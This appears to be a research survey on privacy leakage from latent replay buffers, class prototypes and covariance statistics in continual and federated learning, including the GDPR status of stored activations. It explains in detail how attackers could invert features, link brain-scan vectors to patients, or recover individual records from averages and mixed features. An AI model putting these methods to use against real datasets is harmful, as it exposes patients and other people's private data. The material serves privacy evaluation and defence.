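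These protections are much weaker if Alice has Neil's scan, the frozen encoder and the buffer. She can run the scan through the encoder and search the buffer for the same activation, which a stranger's scan is very unlikely to have produced. The matching record includes Neil's label, so variety among the other labels does not protect him. If there is no match, sampling still helps him, because his scan may have been in the training data without being kept in the buffer. Most neighbours could not run this search because they would not have his scan.

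Domingo-Ferrer also cites a review he co-wrote, in which no membership attack was both reliable and computationally practical against an accurate model that had not overfitted. A model overfits when it learns its training examples too closely to perform well on new ones. The best attacks also require training several extra models to learn how including a given record changes the result. With a buffer of 1,500 records, an attacker only has to run the encoder once and make 1,500 comparisons, whether or not the model overfitted.

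In a property inference attack, the attacker tries to learn something about the training data as a whole, such as whether the images contained noise. Domingo-Ferrer considers these attacks a minor privacy risk because they usually reveal nothing about a particular person. He makes an exception for federated clients whose data concern only one or a few people, such as a phone that trains on its owner's health measurements. A buffer on a personal device often fits this exception, because a general fact about the records may also be a fact about the owner.

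He compares reconstructing a record to guessing a cryptographic key. If the record has 64 or more bits of entropy, trying every possibility is infeasible. That is a good argument if the attacker learns only whether each complete guess is right. But an attacker with the activations also learns how close a guess is, or which part of it is correct. SipIt, for instance, avoids an exhaustive search by confirming one token at a time. Whether such an attacker can recover the record therefore depends on the remaining uncertainty $H(x|z)$ and the difficulty of the search, not on the original entropy $H(x)$.

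The objection that applies best to replay buffers is that an attacker without the original data cannot easily tell whether a reconstruction is correct. Domingo-Ferrer points out that a meaningful image from a gradient inversion attack may not have been in the training data. With a buffer, the attacker at least knows that every activation came from a real input. The attacker can confirm a recovered text by recomputing its activations and comparing them with the stored ones, but this check cannot confirm details that an image generator may have invented. A reconstruction can therefore be strong evidence that a photograph showed a person in a kitchen but weak evidence of who the person was.

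A correct reconstruction may not identify anyone either. Domingo-Ferrer distinguishes identity disclosure, which links a record to a person, from attribute disclosure, which reveals a confidential fact about a known person. Reconstructing an unnamed chest scan does neither unless the attacker can find out whose scan it is. A recognisable face can itself identify the person.

Gradient inversion also requires access to gradients, which in practice mostly limits it to participants in federated or other decentralised training. Feature inversion threatens a local buffer only if someone obtains the buffer. High reconstruction scores show what that person could recover, but they don't measure how likely the theft is.

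### Are stored activations personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would not apply to stored activations if they were anonymous. It covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, either by the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) or by another person. Under this test, deleting the original images does not by itself make the activations anonymous.

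The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, applied the test to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion covers models trained on personal data, so it applies to replay buffers only by analogy, but much of its reasoning fits them well. The Board states that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and that software may be able to extract that information. It also rejects the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous.

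Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant for every person in the training data. A low average reconstruction score would therefore not be enough if the attack still exposed a few people. Regulators should consider the cost and time of an attack, current technology, and unintended third parties who might gain access. An internal system may need less resistance to attack than a public one. Keeping a buffer local therefore helps the legal case for anonymity somewhat, but the controller still has to assess the risk of a leak.

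The EDPB also refers to older guidance under which data may count as anonymous if nobody can single out a record, link it to others or infer information from it. These criteria are awkward to apply to models, which usually do not contain separate records. A latent replay buffer often contains them, so someone who has the original scan can link it to its record and read off the diagnosis. Under this guidance, a buffer of individual activations is harder to call anonymous than a model.

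A hospital that still has its patients' scans could identify people in its buffer without feature inversion, by matching the scans to the stored activations. For the hospital, those activations are almost certainly personal data, even if nobody could reconstruct the scans from them. Inversion matters more when the hospital deletes the scans or gives the buffer to another organisation.

*EDPS v SRB* is the leading case on data transferred between organisations. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body, had collected comments from the former shareholders and creditors of a failed bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so identifying someone required additional information. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people about the transfer.

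The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for every person, because pseudonymisation may, depending on the circumstances, prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But a controller's duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the controller could identify them when it collected the data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the controller, therefore had this duty whether or not Deloitte, the recipient, could identify anyone. The case concerned the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, which uses the same concept of personal data as the GDPR.

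Under the ruling, the same latent replay buffer could be personal data for a hospital but not for a software company that receives it. To treat the buffer as non-personal, the company would need more than an assurance that it has no raw images. If it has the encoder and the activations came from photographs of faces, it might reconstruct a face and search for a match. If they came from chest scans, it would probably need another copy of a scan with a name attached to identify the patient. The hospital would have to inform its patients about the transfer whether or not the buffer is personal data for the company.

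The European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The Commission's wording appears in the Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Under that wording, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. If the organisation passed it to someone who does have such means, it would become personal data only for the recipient. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it departs from the Court's case law and would greatly narrow the concept of personal data.

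The Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations with the European Parliament can start only after Parliament agrees its own position. The existing definition applies until the EU adopts a change.

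The outcome could matter to a company that cannot link the activations it holds to anyone but sends them to a partner that can. Under the Commission's wording, the activations would be personal data only for the partner. Under the alternative text in the Council of the EU's June draft, they could become personal data for the company too. Neither version would exempt a hospital that can match its own buffer to its patients' scans.

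## Can a replay layer be both accurate and hard to invert?

Replaying activations from a later layer usually makes a stolen buffer harder to invert, but it also gave much lower accuracy in the original latent replay experiments. A strong pretrained encoder reduces this tradeoff for ordinary classification, because a pooled vector may be enough. The buffer is still not anonymous, since even a short vector can identify the person it came from.

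### Accuracy at each layer of MobileNet

Pellegrini and colleagues compared replay at eight layers with replay of raw images, storing 1,500 patterns each time. The task was to recognise 50 objects in short videos. The table lists the layers from input to output. The computation column shows how much computation it takes to run one stored pattern through the rest of the network, as a share of the computation for a raw image.

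| Replay layer | Numbers stored per image | Computation | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| raw image | 49,152 | 100% | 77.30% |
| conv5_1/dw | 32,768 | 59.3% | 72.82% |
| conv5_2/dw | 32,768 | 50.1% | 73.21% |
| conv5_3/dw | 32,768 | 40.9% | 73.22% |
| conv5_4/dw | 32,768 | 31.8% | 72.24% |
| conv5_5/dw | 32,768 | 22.6% | 68.59% |
| conv5_6/dw | 8,192 | 13.6% | 65.24% |
| conv6/dw | 16,384 | 9.0% | 59.89% |
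| pool6 | 1,024 | 0.03% | 59.76% |

Without replay, accuracy was about 56%, so replaying raw images added about 21 percentage points. Storing activations from conv5_4/dw kept about three quarters of that gain, while storing those from pool6 kept less than a fifth.

Ageing explains most of the five-point loss at conv5_4/dw. The loss at pool6 is much larger, mainly because only the final classification layer can still learn. The encoder was pretrained on general images, but this task requires telling apart several objects of the same kind. If the frozen layers give two similar cups nearly the same vector, the classifier cannot separate them. With an earlier replay layer, several layers above it can still learn which details distinguish the cups, and the stored maps are more likely to contain those details.

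Accuracy depends more on depth than on size. The map at conv6/dw has twice as many numbers as the map at conv5_6/dw, but accuracy is five points lower. Pool6, the pooled vector, has a sixteenth as many numbers as conv6/dw, and its accuracy is only 0.13 points lower. A designer who cares about privacy therefore has little reason to store conv6/dw. For that designer, conv5_4/dw is also a better choice than conv5_1/dw, because it is three blocks deeper and accuracy drops by only about half a point.

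Pellegrini and colleagues did not attack any of these layers, so we can only estimate how much the layers reveal from results on other networks. The map at conv5_4/dw has two thirds as many numbers as the image, the same ratio as the last block of ResNet-50, where a classifier recognised 36.8% of the reconstructions. But each position in the map covers 16 by 16 pixels, as in the third stage of ResNet-50, where the classifier recognised 69.8%. Reconstructions from conv5_4/dw might fall between these two results, and those from pool6 would probably be much poorer. If so, the MobileNet layers that support learning best also expose the most about the inputs, but nobody has measured both learning and exposure for the same buffer.

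### Do foundation models remove the conflict?

A completely frozen encoder has no ageing problem, and freezing it reduces accuracy only slightly if its features already separate the new classes. In 2022, Ostapenko and colleagues tested this with foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data. They compared a system that replayed pooled or [CLS] vectors from a frozen encoder with one that replayed raw images and trained the whole model.

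Training the whole model brought no average improvement on CIFAR-100 or a collection of bird photographs, both of which have classes that overlap with the pretraining data. It did help on car models and aircraft types, which the encoders had not learned to tell apart, but it took nearly a hundred times as much computation. Even there, at least one frozen encoder matched or beat the best fully trained model. A late, pooled replay layer can therefore be accurate enough with the right encoder, but the designer has to find that encoder.

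More recent results support freezing the encoder. Pretraining alone does not prevent forgetting if the encoder keeps learning. In *Unlocking [CLS] Features for Continual Post-Training* (2025), a pretrained vision transformer that learned CIFAR-100 five classes at a time with plain fine-tuning ended at 48.12% accuracy, compared with 96.21% when trained on all classes together. Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, report that a method with a frozen foundation model can close such a gap entirely on text and image classification. The method stores class statistics and has no trainable weights, so it needs no individual records. However, they leave open what to do when the frozen features are not rich enough to represent a new class.

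With a weak encoder, accuracy and resistance to inversion conflict again. In *Towards Experience Replay for Class-Incremental Learning in Fully-Binary Networks*, Basso-Bert, Molnos and colleagues (2025) studied very small networks whose weights and activations are single bits. On CIFAR-100, latent replay was more accurate than raw replay with buffers smaller than 25 megabits, because each latent record takes up so little space. With larger buffers, raw replay was more accurate because it could keep training the encoder and vary the stored images during training.

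They then used the same collection of object videos as Pellegrini and colleagues, with an encoder pretrained on a much smaller set of images. When the model was told which group of classes each image belonged to, latent replay reached 53.96% and raw replay 59.07%. Without that information, the scores were 17.22% and 44.52%. These results come from a 3-megabit network, so they are weak evidence about large encoders, but running on devices with little memory is one of the main uses of latent replay.

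Smaller records can also expose more people. For the object videos, 80 of the binary network's latent records fitted in the space of one raw image, so a designer who fills the available memory could store records of 80 times as many people as with raw images. Each record might reveal less, but fewer people would be left out of the buffer.

Some tasks need detailed maps even with a strong encoder. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) uses a frozen DINOv3 encoder to find defects in manufactured parts. Its system uses each task's average [CLS] vector only to decide which task a new image belongs to. To detect defects, it stores selected features separately for each location. A medical system that outlines tumours may need similar detail.

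Other ways to raise accuracy could also raise the privacy risk. Ostapenko and colleagues raised accuracy on aircraft by up to about 2.5 points by adding features from an intermediate layer to the final ones. Combining several encoders raised accuracy by ten points when the buffer held two examples per class, but only 0.8 points when it held thirty. In both cases, each record gives an attacker more information about its image.

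The way an encoder is trained may create a similar conflict. Ostapenko and colleagues suggest that training with labels pulls the features of each class towards their average, which makes it harder to separate finer classes later. In their tests, encoders trained without labels did better on cars and aircraft, even though they were pretrained on much less data. Features that keep more of the differences between images of the same class are useful for unfamiliar tasks, but they may also help an attacker reconstruct the images. This is an inference from the accuracy results, since the team did not try to invert the features.

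### FedReplay

*Handling Data Heterogeneity with Generative Replay in Collaborative Learning for Medical Imaging* (Qu, Balachandar and colleagues, 2022) measures accuracy and reconstruction together in the setting closest to latent replay. In its system, FedReplay, one hospital trains an encoder and gives copies to the others. Each hospital runs its images through the encoder once and uploads the latents and labels to a central server, which trains the rest of the network. The data come from different hospitals instead of arriving over time, but the server holds much the same records as a latent replay buffer.

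Qu and colleagues tested the system on classifying photographs of the retina as healthy or diseased. They split a ResNet-34 at three depths and attacked 50 images at each. Like He and colleagues, they used a white-box search with a smoothness penalty, running up to 20,000 steps per image. The storage figures below assume a standard ResNet-34 and images of 224 by 224 pixels, the size used in the attack.

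| Encoder ends after | Numbers stored per image | Accuracy | PSNR of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| first convolution and pooling | 200,704 | 77.20% | 11.64 dB |
| second residual stage | 100,352 | 76.48% | 10.48 dB |
| third residual stage | 50,176 | 75.00% | 9.22 dB |

Moving the split from the first layers to the third stage lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points. Federated averaging, a standard method in which hospitals share model updates, reached 70.65% on the same unevenly divided data, and even the deepest version beat it. These accuracy results suggest that a moderately deep replay layer can work well for this task.

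The reconstruction results are much less reassuring than they look. If pixel values are spread evenly between black and white, a plain mid-grey image has a mean squared error of 1/12 and therefore a PSNR of

$$10\log_{10}12\approx10.8\ \text{dB}.$$

An attacker could get about the same score as the search without looking at the activations. A plain guess would probably score even higher on these photographs, because the team had subtracted the local average colour from each one, leaving many pixels close to the same shade.

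The search by Qu and colleagues scored low even at the first split, where the latents contain more numbers than the image and the encoder has done very little processing. FIA-Flow later reached 30.0 dB from the first stage of ResNet-50, which is deeper in its network than the first split is in theirs. So the search probably failed for reasons unrelated to how much information the latents contained. Their conclusion that deeper encoders protect patients better may still be correct, but this attack was too weak to establish it.

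Another design in the same paper exposes the images more directly. It trains an autoencoder and sends its latents, their labels and the decoder to every hospital, so that each can generate images for replay. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that these images may reveal private patient information and present FedReplay as a way to avoid that risk. FedReplay does not share a decoder, but every participant has the encoder and can train a decoder for it.

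They also applied FedReplay to outlining brain tumours in MRI scans, where it matched a model trained on all the data in one place (an overlap score of 85.4% versus 85.3%). To do so, they split the network after its first block, and they reported no reconstruction test at that split.

### Identifying a person without a picture

Two records are linkable if someone can tell that they belong to the same person, even without reconstructing either record or knowing the person's name. If one record has a name attached, the link also identifies the person in the other. Pooled vectors look like the best compromise between accuracy and resistance to reconstruction, so it matters whether they are linkable.

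Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, tested this with five frozen encoders, each of which turned a scan into a single vector of 384 to 2,048 numbers. The attacker has the released vectors, the public encoder and other scans, possibly of the same patients. For a released vector $z$ and the vector $z'$ of one of the attacker's scans, the similarity is

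$$s(z,z')=\frac{1}{1+\sum_k\dfrac{|z_k-z'_k|}{|z_k|+|z'_k|}} .$$

Suppose the released vector is (2, 4), and the attacker has two scans with vectors (2, 5) and (4, 1). The first gives a sum of 0 + 1/9 and a similarity of 0.90. The second gives 1/3 + 3/5 and a similarity of 0.52. The attacker concludes that the first scan is from the same patient.

On a collection of 523 scans from 69 people, this method picked a scan of the right person up to 99% of the time, depending on the encoder. Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time. On a larger collection of 150 people, whose scans were often years apart, the method was right more than 90% of the time with the most revealing encoder. None of the encoders was trained to identify people. The vectors also revealed the patient's recorded sex with up to 95.5% accuracy, averaged over the two sexes.

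This attack is stronger than searching a buffer for a scan the attacker already has, because it worked with a different scan of the same patient from another visit. A clinic that treated the patient could therefore link its own scan to one in another hospital's buffer and read the diagnosis stored there.

The test was easier than a real attack because every released vector had at least one correct match among the attacker's scans, and there were few other people to confuse it with. The scans also came from the same research collection, so the results may not carry over to two clinics with different scanners. An attacker could still use the same method on a buffer of similar vectors from a public encoder.

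Bajar and colleagues also describe a measure that a hospital could compute before it shares any vectors. If $H$ means that two scans come from the same person, $\bar H$ that they do not, and $t$ is their similarity, the measure is

$$D=\int p(t\mid H)\,\big[P(H\mid t)-P(\bar H\mid t)\big]_+\,dt,$$

where the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. A similarity at which 90% of pairs come from the same person contributes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, weighted by how often same-person pairs have that similarity. The result is 0 if no similarity makes a match more likely than not, and 1 if the similarities separate the two kinds of pair perfectly. It also depends on the assumed share of matching pairs, so a hospital would have to choose a realistic value.

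Operators may not expect this risk. According to *DiffMI* (2025), face-recognition systems often store their vectors unencrypted because people regard them as non-sensitive.

### Identity tests on replayed faces

Researchers have tested whether the data replayed by some methods can be linked to real people, mainly in systems that detect forged faces. A detector has to keep learning new kinds of forgery, so it replays examples of older kinds. These systems replay processed images, not activations, so the results do not show how much a latent replay buffer would reveal.

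*Direct Discrepancy Replay* compares four methods. DFIL and SUR-LID store selected face images. HDP adds stored patterns to faces to imitate older forgeries. The paper's method stores 50 maps per task, each describing differences between real and forged faces, and mixes them with real faces from the current task. The table shows how often the face-recognition network ArcFace linked a replayed face to someone in the earlier data, at thresholds that wrongly accept 1% or 0.1% of strangers.

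| Method | Linked at 1% | Linked at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| DFIL | 47.27% | 27.34% |
| SUR-LID | 44.14% | 24.22% |
| HDP | 16.80% | 5.86% |
| *Direct Discrepancy Replay* | 16.41% | 3.91% |

The methods in the first two rows keep actual images of faces, yet ArcFace linked fewer than half of those images to anyone, perhaps because many forgeries replace or alter the original face. A low score therefore does not mean that the unlinked images are anonymous. The test also used the finished replay images, which in the paper's own method contain a current person's face that would tend to hide an earlier one. Someone who stole the memory could examine the stored maps directly, and the paper reports no attack on those.

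*InfoDense* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) stores only a wedge-shaped piece of each face, at its original quality. ArcFace and a similar network, CosFace, almost never identified the person a piece came from, while whole faces remained almost perfectly identifiable even after strong image compression. When the system pasted the pieces onto current faces for training, the networks found the original person at most 0.02% of the time, even with three guesses.

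However, ArcFace and CosFace are designed for whole faces, so their failure does not show that a piece with an eye or a mouth is anonymous. An attacker could train a network to match partial faces. Anyone with the original photograph could compare pixels, because the system stores them unchanged.

*When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes* (2025) also reports low recognition rates for replayed faces, here produced by an image generator. Like the other two papers, it uses standard recognition networks rather than an attack designed for the stored material.

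### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run a current generative attack on an ordinary latent replay buffer. FedReplay comes closest, but its attack had no generative prior. Other research on replay memories covers different attacks. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) studies an attacker who changes the labels in a buffer to corrupt later training. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* tests membership inference against a noisy covariance matrix. The term "model inversion" can also mislead, because in continual learning it often means generating replay images from the trained model, as in *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* (2025).

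The gap is smaller for language models. Słowikowski and Majewski note that their results apply directly to systems that store last-layer hidden states. They add that fine-tuning on specialised text might make recovery easier, because it narrows the range of likely words. Stored hidden states from medical notes could therefore be easier to invert than those from the web text they tested.

For images, a direct experiment could use tools that already exist:

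1. Train a latent replay system on photographs of people or on medical scans, once for each candidate replay layer. Include an early map, a late map and a pooled vector, and record the final accuracy of each version.
2. At the end of training, copy the buffer, the labels and the current encoder, as a thief would. Keep the stored activations as they are, so that the test includes any ageing.
3. Run public images of other people through the encoder, and use the resulting pairs to train a decoder and FIA-Flow. Attack a random selection of records with DRAG as well. For pooled vectors, use an attack designed for single vectors.
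4. Repeat the attacks with fresh activations, to measure the effect of ageing, and with only the original public encoder, to measure the benefit of stealing the system's own.
5. Give the image generator each record's label but the activations of a different record. Any similarity that remains comes from the label or the generator, not from the stored activations.
6. Report the share of records that the attacks recover, not only the average score. For people, also test whether the reconstruction or the stored vector matches a different photograph of the same person.

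At about 33 minutes per image, DRAG could attack 100 records in a manageable 55 hours, and the trained attacks could cover the whole buffer. The researchers' main choice would be what counts as a recovered record, which they should decide before seeing the results.

Plotting each layer's accuracy against the share of records recovered or linked would show whether any layer does well on both. Even if the attacks recovered none of 1,500 records from different people, the true recovery rate in similar buffers could be as high as about 0.2%, at 95% confidence. A later attack might also succeed where these failed.

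## Do class averages and generated features leak less than stored activations?

An average over many people's activations reveals much less about each person than a stored record does, and replay systems that keep only such summaries can still be accurate. The protection weakens when few people contribute to the average, and it can fail completely if an attacker has two versions of the average. Tests of this protection are hard to interpret because several used attacks that also failed on ordinary activations.

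### Replay without individual records

A prototype $\mu_c$ records only the average of a class $c$, so many systems also store a covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$. They then replay artificial features drawn from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance. One Gaussian describes a class badly if the class contains distinct groups, such as front and side views of a car. A Gaussian mixture handles this by adding several Gaussians with weights $\pi_k$ that sum to 1:

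$$p(z\mid c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

To draw a feature, the system picks one of the $K$ Gaussians according to the weights and samples from it.

Beitollahi, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Parametric Feature Transfer*, used such mixtures in FedPFT, a form of federated learning in which each client communicates only once. Each client runs its images through a public encoder, fits a mixture to the features of each class, and sends the mixtures to a server, which trains a classifier on features sampled from them. On CIFAR-100, split among 50 clients, a classifier trained on the real features reached 73.50% accuracy. Training on samples from one simple Gaussian per class and client gave 60.16%, and using 50 Gaussians per class and client gave 71.88%.

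That gain in accuracy probably comes with some loss of privacy. The clients held an average of only ten images per class, unevenly divided, so many of the 50 Gaussians must have been fitted to very few images. A Gaussian fitted to one example is centred exactly on that example's features. The largest mixtures in this test took up 1.2 gigabytes, about twelve times as much as the raw features (97 megabytes), so they had room for every record.

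*Domain-incremental white blood cell classification with privacy-aware continual learning* (Kumari, Bozorgpour and colleagues, 2025) uses kernel density estimation, which places a small cloud of probability around each stored point. The system sorts the features of each hospital's images into ten clusters and stores only the cluster centres, or 40 vectors for four datasets. To replay old data, it draws features from the clouds around these centres and labels them with the previous version of the model.

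The comparison with latent replay is useful because both methods stored 40 vectors. With UNI, an encoder trained on pathology images, the cluster centres averaged 90.5% accuracy and latent replay averaged 86.3%. The centres were also more accurate with the other three encoders. A larger buffer might have reversed the result, but averages can be the better choice when memory is very small.

A system can instead train a neural network to generate old data. *Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes* (Salami, Buzzega and colleagues, 2024) describes TARGET, a federated method in which a central generator produces synthetic images and the server sends them to the clients. A generator has no separate record for each person, but it may still memorise individual images. Beitollahi and colleagues saw this in the diffusion model they had trained for an attack. The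 model perfectly reproduced test images that closely matched images in its training set, so they had to remove the 1,000 closest matches from the test. A generator trained on patients' scans could leak in the same way.

### When an average hides an example

Suppose a class contains two feature vectors, (2, 6) and (4, 2). Their average is (3, 4). The vectors (1, 1) and (5, 7) have the same average, as do infinitely many other pairs, so the average alone does not determine either vector. But if the class has only one example, the average is that example's feature vector, and the prototype is the same as an ordinary latent replay record.

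An attacker with two versions of an average can also isolate an example. Let $m_n$ be the average of the first $n$ vectors. When the system adds the next example and updates the average, the new vector is

$$z_{n+1}=(n+1)\,m_{n+1}-n\,m_n .$$

If the third vector is (9, 1), the average moves from (3, 4) to (5, 3). The attacker calculates 3 × (5, 3) − 2 × (3, 4) = (9, 1) and can then use any attack that works on a single vector. Someone with two backups of the system could do this if the system also stored the number of examples. If several examples arrived between the backups, the attacker would recover only their average.

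Deleting a person's data creates the same problem. The system can remove one vector from an average exactly, which is an advantage over a neural network. But anyone who has the averages from before and after the deletion can calculate the removed vector.

In federated learning, a participant can subtract its own contribution. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Model Aggregation for Federated Learning with Domain Skew*, studied a system in which clients hold different kinds of images, such as photographs and sketches. The server groups similar clients and averages their prototypes for each class. If $s$ is the average for a group of $n$ clients and $p$ is the attacker's own prototype, then

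$$\frac{n\,s-p}{n-1}$$

is the exact average of the other clients' prototypes. With two clients, it is the other client's prototype. In the tests on Office-Caltech-10, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, each client had between 112 and 268 images in ten classes, so a prototype typically covered about 11 to 27 images.

### What a covariance matrix adds

A covariance matrix can reveal much more than an average. For the vectors (2, 6) and (4, 2), dividing by the number of examples gives

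$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\-2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

With only two examples, this matrix equals $hh^\top$, where $h$ is half the difference between them. Here $h$ is (1, −2), up to sign. Adding it to the mean (3, 4) gives (4, 2), and subtracting it gives (2, 6). Anyone with the mean and the full covariance can therefore recover both vectors exactly.

A diagonal covariance keeps only the variance of each number, here 1 and 4. The examples could then be (2, 6) and (4, 2), or (2, 2) and (4, 6). With vectors of 768 numbers, there would be $2^{767}$ possible pairs, so a diagonal matrix is more private than a full one. Salami and colleagues use diagonal matrices in HGP, their method for federated continual learning, to save computation and keep the calculations stable. Full matrices needed nearly 300,000 numbers per class instead of 768 and gave no consistent gain in accuracy.

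With more than two examples, the mean and full covariance no longer determine the individual vectors, but they still restrict where those vectors can lie. Any $n$ points lie in a flat space of at most $n-1$ dimensions (a plane for three points), and the mean and covariance determine that space exactly. If the features have many more dimensions than there are examples, a recording that was not among the examples probably has features outside this space. An attacker who already has a recording could therefore check whether it contributed to the statistics.

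This weakens the privacy argument in *WiMoT* that many sets of recordings share the same mean and covariance. They do, which makes reconstruction difficult. But the system stores full covariance matrices for 512-dimensional features, and some come from as few as 42 recordings, whose features lie in a space of at most 41 dimensions. In principle, someone with the encoder and a candidate recording could check for a match almost as reliably as with a buffer of individual features. A compressed version of the system keeps only 32 directions of each covariance matrix and loses at most 0.49 percentage points of accuracy. This compression would disrupt the exact check, although the remaining directions could still give the attacker some evidence.

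### Mixing features with an average

Wu and colleagues also tried to obscure individual features by mixing them with prototypes. A client takes an image's features $r$ and the average $s$ for the same class from one group of clients, and uploads

$$v=(1-\alpha)\,r+\alpha\,s,$$

where $\alpha$ is a random number, for example between 0.2 and 0.5. It repeats this with the corresponding average from every other group. The server trains the classifier on these mixed features.

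Because the server knows every $s$, it can reverse the mixing despite the random numbers. Each mixed feature lies on the straight line between $s$ and $r$, so two mixed features from the same image give two lines that cross at $r$. Suppose the image's features are (2, 6). Mixing them equally with (4, 4) gives (3, 5), and mixing three quarters of them with a quarter of (0, 0) gives (1.5, 4.5). The line from (4, 4) through (3, 5) and the line from (0, 0) through (1.5, 4.5) meet at (2, 6). In a space with thousands of dimensions, two lines almost never meet by chance, so the server could also work out which mixed features came from the same image.

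The system may also leak images through the vectors it uses to group clients. Each client sends the server ten of these vectors, calculated directly from the pixels of its images rather than from features. Each vector is a weighted sum of the client's images in one class, at a resolution of 32 by 32, so the server can display it as a picture without inverting anything. If a client has only one image in a class, the vector is that image at a different brightness.

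### Reconstruction from real and sampled features

The strongest reconstruction test is the one on FedPFT. Beitollahi and colleagues gave the attacker 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and their features, and trained a diffusion model to generate an image from a feature vector. They attacked 9,000 other images. For comparison, they matched each of the 9,000 with the most similar image in the attacker's training set, to show how much resemblance an attacker could get without stolen features.

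The vectors in the table come from a ResNet-50 unless labeled as coming from a masked autoencoder, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images. "Closest 1%" means the 90 images with the highest SSIM to a reconstruction or training picture. Only someone with the originals could select them.

| What the attacker used | Images scored | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real features | all | 13.5 dB | 0.384 |
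| Real features | 1% chosen by the attacker | 14.7 dB | 0.297 |
| Real features | closest 1% | 16.5 dB | 0.257 |
| Real masked-autoencoder features | closest 1% | 19.5 dB | 0.181 |
| Features sampled from a mixture | closest 1% | 14.7 dB | 0.423 |
| Attacker's own training pictures | closest 1% | 14.7 dB | 0.389 |

Reconstructions from real features were clearly closer to the originals than the best matches among the training pictures, but reconstructions from the mixtures were not. Any resemblance between a mixture's reconstruction and a private image was therefore about what one would expect between two pictures of the same kind of object.

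The attacker could also pick out good reconstructions from real features without seeing the originals, by generating ten images from each vector and selecting the vectors whose images agreed most. These reconstructions had a much lower LPIPS distance than average. The result for the masked autoencoder also supports the earlier concern about encoders trained to reconstruct images, such as the one Tasai and colleagues used for chest scans.

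Sampling helps to hide individuals. A random sample has twice the expected squared error of the average, so it is a worse guess at a person's features. The same is true of images drawn at random from those that fit an activation.

The test decoded random samples from the mixtures, but the server receives the mixtures themselves, so a real attacker would decode their centres instead. The centre of a Gaussian that describes hundreds of images would probably give a generic picture, but the centre of one that describes a single image would be that image's real features, from which the same diffusion model could partly reconstruct the image. A stronger test would decode every centre and report the results by the number of images behind it.

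### Attacks too weak to compare the summaries

Wu and colleagues attacked real features, prototypes and mixed features with the same plain pixel search, run for 800 steps. The table shows the PSNR on Office-Caltech-10 and on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

| Target | Office-Caltech-10 | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Real features of one image | 8.43 dB | 9.13 dB |
| One client's prototype | 9.52 dB | 9.00 dB |
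| Average of several clients' prototypes | 9.19 dB | 10.07 dB |
| Mixed features | 6.92 dB | 7.58 dB |

The mixed features scored lowest, but this does not show that they are safest. All these scores are below the roughly 10.8 dB that a plain grey image gets when pixel values are evenly spread. If an attack cannot reconstruct an image from unprotected features, its failure on altered features is no evidence that altering them protects the image. The attack also did not use the prototypes, which the server knows and could use to undo the mixing before starting the search.

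The attacks on HGP have the same weakness. Salami and colleagues first attacked the features of a real training image by adjusting an image-generating network until its output had nearly the same features, but the result revealed at most the class. They then searched for an image that matched a feature drawn from a prototype, and got shapeless noise. They conclude from these examples that prototypes preserve privacy. But the first attack failed even on a real image, and neither used a pretrained image generator. Current generative attacks are much stronger, and even the older diffusion attack on FedPFT recovered part of the image from a single vector.

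*PROTEAN* (Chennoufi, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which the attack worked, but only on averages. The system lets organisations train a shared detector of cyberattacks by exchanging a prototype for each type. Its inputs are network traffic measurements, which are easier to search for than images. The attacker looks for an input whose features match a client's prototype, and the team compares the result with the average of the client's real inputs in that class. The mean squared error was 74 on one dataset, compared with 1,113 for a random guess, and 67 on another, compared with 1,380.

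The attack therefore recovered the typical measurements of each class quite accurately. Chennoufi and colleagues regard this as a limited leak because it does not reproduce individual records. That is reasonable when a class has thousands of records. But PROTEAN is meant to help organisations recognise attacks that few of them have seen, and the first organisation to see a new attack may have only a handful of examples, so their average could be close to a real record. The average itself may also be sensitive, since it could show how attackers behave on one company's network.

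### Finding members of an average

Membership inference gives clearer evidence than reconstruction, because it measures how much one example affects the stored statistics. Salami and colleagues gave an attacker a client's prototype for one class, along with feature vectors of that class from both that client and others. The attacker had to decide which vectors the client had used. Since all the vectors belonged to the same class, recognising the class did not help.

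On ImageNet-A, photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, each prototype covered about 15 examples on average. The AUC was between 76% and 85%, depending on how the attacker compared the vectors. When the attacker could wrongly flag only 1% of non-members, it found 22% to 30% of the members. On EuroSAT, which contains satellite images, the prototypes covered about 160 examples. The AUC fell to 54–56%, and the attacker found about 3% of members. CIFAR-100 gave similar results to EuroSAT.

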